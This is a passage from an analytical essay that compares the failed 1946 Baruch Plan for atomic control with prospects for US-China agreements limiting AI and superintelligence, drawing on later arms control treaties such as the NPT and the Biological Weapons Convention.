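President Truman could offer to hand over Hanford and Oak Ridge because his government owned them, but no president could offer an AI company's models or data centres in the same way. Abecassis and colleagues report that American companies expected to spend more than $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. To transfer any of this to an international body, or even promise to keep it idle, Washington would have to bind the companies by law, buy them or take them over.

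The companies also influence what their government wants. Rendall and colleagues argue that much of the lobbying for a race with China comes from the technology industry. They compare it with earlier cases in which foreign threats were exaggerated by groups with inside knowledge and something to gain. They quote Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who in August 2026 stressed the importance of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

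But the industry is divided. In November Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy*, wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, responded by calling on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Her proposal would require legislation, whereas Truman could have halted atomic weapons development by order.

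Private ownership complicates even modest cooperation. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to warn each other about serious AI incidents. As Triolo points out in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, each government would first need rules requiring its large companies to report them. A government that relies on companies to report their accidents may also not know how good their best models are, so it could misjudge its lead as badly as Groves did.

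Washington does directly control permission to export chips. It could offer China more chips in return for limits on training, without taking over any company. The most advanced chip China can now buy under licence is Nvidia's H200, and Bessent says Chinese customers have placed few orders because they are trying to build their own. If so, China may value the offer less than it once would have.

China's leading developers are companies too. NIPP expects the Communist Party to use its influence over them to cheat on an agreement, but that influence would also help Beijing enforce an agreement if it wanted one, perhaps more easily than Washington could.

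### Whether China is racing

The Soviet Union was plainly trying to catch up in 1946, since Stalin had ordered a crash programme the year before. It is much less clear that China is trying to reach superintelligence first.

Many Americans assume that their country's lead in AI resembles its atomic monopoly. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The political scientist Graham Allison places AI at the forefront of the "fiercest Thucydidean rivalry history has ever seen", meaning a contest between an established power and a rising one, and thinks the United States can win it. Such statements are good evidence of how Washington sees the contest but weak evidence of what Beijing intends.

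Rendall and colleagues trace most of the talk of a race to Americans. They add that neither the United States nor China has shown the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Washington let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which seems inconsistent with a race.

The argument from missing controls weakened within a few months. China proposed export controls on its leading AI models in October, and the United States restricted China's access to overseas computing in November. At the end of November, Beijing announced controls on certain legged robots and related software, some of which have military uses. These robot controls have little to do with superintelligence, and they may be a bargaining move. The Business Times' *China imposes export controls on certain robots and related technology* (2026) suggests they could give China leverage, and they came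 two weeks before a planned summit.

Xi Jinping's public statements suggest that China is not racing for sole possession of AI. In July he said AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026), and he has proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies. Giving models away is an unlikely way to seek a monopoly, but it is a sensible policy for a follower because it wins foreign users and makes it harder for the leader to have a monopoly. Public statements also don't settle what a country's aims are. Stalin publicly endorsed strict international control in 1946 while his own bomb programme continued.

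The disagreement is partly about what counts as racing. A country can work hard to improve its companies and its army without trying to build a superintelligence. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council says the Chinese armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than their adversaries. Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, thinks China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up. Liao and McGuire may both be right even if Rendall and colleagues are right about superintelligence.

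### What the two governments said in late 2026

The United States led in atomic technology in 1946 and proposed international control, which the Soviet Union refused, but in 2026 the United States leads in AI and objects to international control. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, President Trump said the United States would oppose "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and anything meant to stifle it. He called the technology "almost completely good", with some bad elements that people had to manage carefully. Xi Jinping told him the same day that the two countries should coordinate to prevent AI risks and keep AI under human control, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, which cites Chinese state media.

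The reversal is only partial. Gromyko's draft also came from the country that was behind, and China, like the Soviet Union, might gain from rules that slow the leader. Trump's position isn't entirely consistent. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* mentions a Fox News report, also from 19 November, in which Trump said he and Xi both wanted regulations.

After Xi's visit to Washington in late September, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The Americans call the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, but the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the name does not mean that the talks are about AI far more capable than humans. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI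 tensions*). China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, without adopting it (quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*).

In a November speech, Bessent said the dialogue had begun. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). This exchange would be useful and would not require either country to stop anything.

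After the Shenzhen meeting he announced a more specific agreement between Trump and Xi, that AI should never launch a major military action without human involvement. No written statement from the talks included this. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, on the Czech site Volny.centrum.cz, points out that China's own account mentions human control of AI but no limits on military systems. The article also recalls that President Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 to keep decisions about nuclear weapons in human hands. Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance with the new understanding, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

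None of these announcements limits how capable an AI system either country may build. McGuire thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. By early December the two leaders were due to meet again in Miami, with their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved.

### What near parity and a sudden leap would change

A small gap between American and Chinese models is somewhat encouraging for supporters of international control. The United States would not have to give up something only it has, and China would not have to accept a permanent second place. If both stopped large training runs on the same day, each would give up about the same amount, so they could avoid arguing over who disarms first.

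This works better for a limit on training than for a limit on chips. A treaty that froze each country's stock of chips would preserve an American advantage of perhaps five to one, and Beijing could object to it much as Moscow objected to Baruch's stages. Evening out the stocks by giving China more chips would be very hard to defend in Washington.

Near parity also gives sceptics an argument. McGuire thinks it complicates cooperation because China believes it can catch up. In the acceptance calculation given earlier, that belief makes continuing development more attractive. Bessent instead concludes from the rivalry that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. If the United States paused alone for longer than its lead, it would expect to be behind China when the pause ended.

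A short lead also leaves little time for diplomacy. The UNAEC took six and a half months to get from Baruch's speech to its first vote, which settled nothing. A four-month lead would be gone before a commission working at that pace had reported.

AI that speeds up its own development could change this quickly. Abecassis and colleagues warn that gaps between countries might then widen dramatically. If an American company found a way to do AI research ten times as fast, and a rival needed four months to copy it, the company would make 40 months of ordinary progress in that time, a little more than the time between Baruch's speech and the Soviet bomb. This research would need a lot of compute for experiments, so the American lead in chips makes an American leap more likely than a Chinese one. Some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues expect spies to make any such advantage short-lived.

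An AI monopoly would differ from the atomic one in two ways. First, it would initially belong to a company, and the American government might hear about it late. Second, while nobody doubted after Hiroshima that the United States had the bomb, China might not hear about an American leap in AI, or might believe in one that had not happened. As Rendall and colleagues point out, AI systems are harder to count than missiles.

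Besides the risk of preventive war, Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

The possibility of a leap in AI gives the United States and China a reason to negotiate while neither knows which of them will make it. China has the stronger reason because it has fewer chips. The American government may think its companies will probably make the leap first, which would help explain Trump's refusal to accept international rules.

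## What one failed negotiation can show, and the lessons drawn from it

People who cite the Baruch Plan's failure as an argument against international control of AI may be making any of three claims. The weakest is that the terms Baruch offered failed. A stronger one is that any terms would have failed in 1946. The strongest is that similar terms will fail for AI. Each needs different evidence, and a good argument for the second can weaken the case for the third.

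### What each claim needs

Baruch's terms failed, but the negotiations tested little else because the American terms hardly changed. OSTI reports that American officials disagreed about the veto but never considered concessions on the Authority or the stages. They thought Soviet troops threatened Europe while American soldiers were going home, and they would not give up the atomic deterrent without adequate controls.

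The Soviet side moved slightly in the six months after Baruch's speech, although Atomic Archive reports no movement by either side. According to the Wilson Center documents, Stalin approved Molotov's proposal for special inspection bodies on 9 November 1946, and remarked that control of atomic energy, unlike control of other arms cuts, would be permanent. He conceded nothing about who would own the mines and plants, but nobody found out how he would have answered a better American offer.

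Showing that any terms would have failed requires evidence of what Stalin would have accepted. Gromyko's recollection and the crash programme of 1945 both suggest that Stalin wanted his own bomb whatever the Americans offered. Zaidi and Dafoe think better policymaking would probably not have saved the talks, and they list much larger changes that might have. Stalin might have died in late 1945 and left more accommodating successors. The two countries might have had fewer conflicts in Europe and Asia, or roughly equal military power, which would have made an even bargain easier to find. Their leaders might have been far more afraid of an arms race. Under the conditions of 1946, then, any terms would probably have failed, though the Soviet evidence is thin.

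The third claim needs evidence that the causes of the failure are present again. It gets surprisingly little help from the second. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that rivals can never agree to such control and that they can when conditions are right. If they never can, the talks of 1946 were certain to fail. If they sometimes can, the talks had some chance *f* of failing anyway. After the failure, the reader should believe "never" with probability

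1 ÷ (1 + *f*)

If conditions in 1946 were fair, *f* might be 0.5, and the probability of "never" would rise from 50% to 67%. If conditions were as bad as Zaidi and Dafoe believe, *f* might be 0.95, and the probability would rise only to 51%. So the more hopeless the talks were, the less we can learn from their failure about talks held under other conditions.

A sceptic about international control of AI therefore has to identify particular causes of the Baruch Plan's failure and show that they also apply to AI. The conflict between inspection and secrecy probably does, but the two sides are much less unequal than they were in 1946, at least in AI models, where the gap seems to be a matter of months.

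### What the NPT asked of the great powers

Later agreements are a better guide to what rivals will accept than one failure, and people on both sides of the AI debate cite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Besides restricting countries without nuclear weapons, the treaty requires the five countries that may keep theirs not to help anyone else get such weapons and to negotiate in good faith about disarmament.

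The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was weak at first, and Asterisk compares it in its early years to a white picket fence. France and China declined to join, as did Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa, some of which had weapons programmes. Verification was poor, and the treaty was due to last only 25 years. It became stronger later. France and China joined in 1992, the members made it permanent in 1995, and they gave the IAEA wider powers after inspectors discovered that Iraq, a member, had hidden a weapons programme.

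The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's record is better than most people expected. In 1960 John F. Kennedy warned that 10, 15 or 20 countries might have nuclear weapons by the end of 1964. Nine countries have them today, and only three of those got them after the treaty took effect in 1970, according to a chapter by Rosenthal and Stern (2019) in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*. South Africa built a few and dismantled them, and three former Soviet republics gave up the ones they had inherited.

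Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the treaty worked because the great powers made it central to their foreign policy, protecting countries that complied and threatening those that did not. Rosenthal and Stern give some of the credit to export controls, sanctions and occasional force, such as Israel's bombing of a Syrian reactor in 2007.

The NPT shows that rivals can work together to restrain other countries, but it is much weaker evidence that they will restrain themselves. The rivals could also tolerate some cheating, because the tenth country to get the bomb changes the balance of power far less than the first did. The treaty survived South Africa building nuclear weapons undetected, but an agreement to prevent superintelligence might not survive even one such case.

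### Whether great powers give up weapons they need

The Biological Weapons Convention is a harder test, because some of the great powers that signed it had biological weapons. A 1925 protocol had banned only their use in war. President Nixon renounced American biological weapons in 1969, before the convention opened for signature in April 1972. Members may not develop, make or keep the weapons, and must destroy their stocks or convert them to peaceful use. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) counts 187 members and describes the convention as the first multilateral treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction.

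Emery-Xu and colleagues claim that major powers limit a powerful military technology only when they have a substitute, and they don't accept the Biological Weapons Convention as a counterexample. A biological weapon could infect the side that used it, and nuclear weapons served the same purpose better. British analysts judged at the time that biological warfare had a "negligible additional deterrent effect" next to the hydrogen bomb. The ban also kept a cheap weapon away from poorer countries. The great powers signed without inspections because they did not think a violation would put them in serious danger, and the Soviet Union then ran a large secret programme.

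Other agreements show much the same pattern.

| Agreement | What the great powers gave up | What they still had | How they checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Nuclear weapons in orbit | Missiles on land and at sea | Space is easy to observe |
| NPT, 1968 | Helping others to get the bomb | Their own nuclear weapons | IAEA inspections of the other members |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Biological weapons | Nuclear weapons | No inspections |
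| Missile defence treaty, 1972 | Most missile defences | The ability to retaliate | Satellites |
| Intermediate-range missile treaty, 1987 | Ground-launched missiles of medium range | Long-range missiles, and others on ships and aircraft | Inspectors on site |

The pattern is fairly convincing, but "substitute" is a loose term. Great powers have large arsenals, so when one gives up a weapon, a historian can nearly always find another that made the loss bearable. A clear counterexample would be a great power that gave up its best weapon while a rival might secretly keep the same one, and no treaty in the table resembles that. The 1987 treaty does count against a related claim by Emery-Xu and colleagues, that major powers will not allow invasive monitoring, because Soviet and American inspectors spent years at each other's missile factories.

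What the rule predicts for superintelligence depends on what leaders think it is. If they think it is a weapon that would defeat all others, they will see no substitute for it, and the rule predicts that nobody will give it up. If they think nobody can control it, they will see it as something like a biological weapon that infects the side that uses it, and they could get most of what they want from weaker AI and the nuclear weapons they already have. The history of arms control cannot show which view is right.

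### Softer terms and earlier talks

Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, thought during the talks that the United States should soften its terms. Zaidi and Dafoe recount his argument that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, its uranium deposits and the state of its research. Baruch wanted the Soviets to reveal both before the United States decided whether to continue negotiating. Wallace also thought the fight over the veto was pointless, because if a country broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond anyway, even by going to war. Truman dismissed him in September 1946. RAND's researchers draw a similar lesson for AI when they warn against terms that lock in one country's lead.

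Later treaties support this advice but also show its drawback. The superpowers accepted the NPT partly because it left their own arsenals alone. They accepted the 1972 biological convention partly because it had no inspectors, and one of them violated it. Softening an agreement's terms wins signatures by making the agreement do less. Wallace's complaint was mostly about the order of the steps, which negotiators can change without weakening the final controls. Under the 1987 treaty, the two sides destroyed their missiles over the same three years while each monitored the other. An AI agreement could copy that approach more safely than it could omit inspections.

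Another lesson is to negotiate before anyone has a monopoly. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that limits on AI may be easiest to agree on before one country pulls far ahead, since a clear leader would demand a great deal in exchange for giving up its lead. The Outer Space Treaty fits this advice, because weapons in orbit had little military use at the time. So does the ban on blinding lasers, which Paul Scharre discusses in *Army of None* (2018). Scharre thinks early bans are easier than late ones because governments unsure of a weapon's value may not want to start an arms race over it, but also harder because they may not understand how terrible the weapon is until someone uses it.

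The NPT and the 1987 treaty show that early talks are not essential. Early talks are more attractive for AI than they were for the bomb, since nobody has built a superintelligence and the leading countries are closely matched. But Hatz notes that in a 2022 model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues, races between closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous. A deal may therefore be easiest to reach when the lack of one is most dangerous.

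### Secrecy and the public

Zaidi and Dafoe blame secrecy for some of Washington's worst judgments, and Bohr had hoped that openness would remove suspicion altogether. In August 1945 the American government published the Smyth Report, an official account of how it had built the bomb, though this was not openness on Bohr's terms. Groves supported publication because he wanted to justify the project's cost and set limits on what people could discuss. The Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies of a translation, which helped the Soviet programme, but there is no sign that the report made Moscow trust Washington more.

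Later arms control treaties relied on a different kind of openness. Governments let each other see how many weapons they had and where, but not how to make them. In the missile defence treaty, each side promised not to hide things from the other's satellites. This suggests that governments should be open about how many AI chips they have, where the chips are, and what their best models can do, but more careful about sharing training methods. The distinction is harder to keep in AI because demonstrating what a model can do may give rivals ideas.

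Several sources advise preparing the public. Zaidi and Dafoe see public opinion as a possible source of support for cooperation. ControlAI wants countries to reach a common understanding of the danger before they work on trust and sovereignty. The best example in favour of this advice is the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which followed years of public alarm about radioactive fallout.

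Public alarm can also make compromise harder. Baruch had told Americans so often how much the veto mattered that he had little room to give way on it. After the Soviet test of 1949, fear of the bomb made some Americans want to attack first. *Newsweek* reported in February 1950 that members of Congress were beginning to discuss preventive war, until then an almost forbidden subject. A campaign that teaches people only that superintelligence is dangerous could have the same effect. People would also need to hear what their own country might have to concede, and why the danger would remain even if their side won the race.

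### Small steps or patience

Supporters of partial measures can cite the most successes. ControlAI points to the SALT talks. In "Chips for Peace" (2024), which Hatz also reviews, O'Keefe adapts Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace. Participating countries would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits widely, and restrict the supply of chips and other essential inputs to countries that stayed out. The history of nuclear arms control suggests that small agreements can lead to larger ones. The test ban of 1963 was followed by the NPT in 1968, the first limits on missiles in 1972, and the destruction of a whole class of missiles after 1987.

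But the world's nuclear arsenals roughly doubled over those years, from more than 30,000 warheads in 1963 to more than 60,000 in the mid-1980s. The agreements made the arms race somewhat safer without stopping it. That was a reasonable result for weapons that both sides could own for decades without using, but it would be a poor one for a technology that might be dangerous as soon as someone built it. Partial measures can also weaken over time. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that the strict Western export controls of the Cold War gave way to a looser arrangement when the Soviet threat disappeared.

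The nuclear timeline supports RAND's advice to wait until the major powers feel vulnerable to each other, since the NPT came 19 years after the Soviet bomb. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026) offers a related explanation for the delay. RAND and affiliated researchers needed about fifteen years to work out ideas such as deterrence, crisis stability and second-strike capability (being able to retaliate after an attack), which the institute believes made nuclear governance possible. The paper calls for an independent research institution to do the same for AI, where people cannot yet agree on what "AI safety" means.

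Waiting was dangerous, though. The Cuban Missile Crisis took place during those 19 years, and the world got through it partly by luck. AI may also leave less time. MIRI's researchers estimate that the compute needed to train a given model falls by a factor of three every year. If that continued for fifteen years, the compute needed would fall by a factor of about 14 million. Progress may well slow down before then, but even a small part of that fall would make controls on chips useless. The research the institute wants is a good idea, but it is a weak reason to postpone talks, because governments can fund research and negotiate at the same time.

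### Differences that change the bargain

The most obvious difference is that AI has had no Hiroshima. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that the accident risks of AI are more subtle, depend more on theory, and can seem far-fetched. This makes agreement harder, because leaders have to make real sacrifices to prevent something nobody has seen. But Hiroshima also revealed what Rosenthal and Stern call the greatest secret of all, that the bomb worked, and Stalin ordered his crash programme the same month. When a technology has not yet shown its full power, governments have less reason either to stop developing it or to pursue it whatever the consequences.

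Commercial value mostly makes agreement harder. In 1946 atomic power was still only a hope, so a ban would have cost companies almost nothing. AI already earns a great deal of money, and every month of a halt would cost identifiable companies money, which they would lobby to protect. But commercial value also gives negotiators something to trade. The NPT offered countries peaceful nuclear technology in return for not acquiring nuclear weapons, even though reactors can also produce material for bombs. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. An AI company can sell the use of a model over the internet without handing over the model, so countries could share the benefits at less risk.

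Software is easy to copy, so AI disarmament is nearly impossible to verify. Inspectors can watch a government dismantle a warhead, but they can never be sure that it has deleted the last copy of a model. This is much less of a problem for a ban on building new models. As AI Frontiers points out, even the oldest and simplest nuclear weapon matters enormously in international politics. An old AI model gives little advantage over people who have one just as good, so a hidden copy would not matter much if everyone had stopped at about the same level. The ease of copying therefore strengthens MIRI's case for stopping before anyone trains a dangerous model.

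Superintelligence could destroy the people who built it, whereas an atomic bomb was fairly safe in its owner's hands. Of the differences between the two, this one favours agreement most. A government that believes it would lose control of a superintelligence has a reason to stop that doesn't depend on what its rival does. This reason disappears if one side thinks it alone has learned to control the technology. Leaders may also discount the danger. In 1946 most American policymakers looked no more than about a decade ahead.

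Zaidi and Dafoe mention another difference that favoured agreement when they wrote in 2021, though it may no longer do so. They thought the interests of the United States and the Soviet Union had been more directly opposed than those of the great powers in 2021, and that the two countries had known less about each other. The strategic value of AI counts against agreement, since it may never level off as that of nuclear weapons did.

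### What should change a fair reader's mind

New evidence about 1946 would matter less than people might expect. An order from Stalin to reject any American offer would nearly prove the second claim but barely affect the third. An order to accept foreign inspectors if the United States stopped making bombs would be more important. It would suggest that even a deeply suspicious government would have accepted inspection on some terms, and that the United States never offered them.

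Events in AI could provide better evidence than the failure of the Baruch Plan. The sceptics' case would be stronger if Washington or Beijing responded to a serious accident, plainly caused by loss of control, by hiding it or speeding up AI development. A refusal by either government to try a low-risk step, such as a joint inspection of a single data centre with no military work in it, would also support the sceptics. So could technical progress. Vermeer suggests that AI which is both very risky and widely accessible may need governance more like that of genetic engineering than that of nuclear technology. If researchers learned to train dangerous models on a few dozen chips, a design based on the Atomic Development Authority would no longer suit AI, even if both governments were willing to agree to it.

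Supporters of control would have a stronger case if the United States and China reported their own accidents through the new incident channel, including embarrassing ones. The case would be stronger still if each country let the other confirm that it had stopped a large training run, because both would give something up and risk being cheated. The strongest evidence would be a great power giving up a capability it valued and could not replace, which would break the pattern that Emery-Xu and colleagues found. A signed treaty without inspections should count for much less, since the Soviet Union signed one in 1972 and went on making biological weapons.
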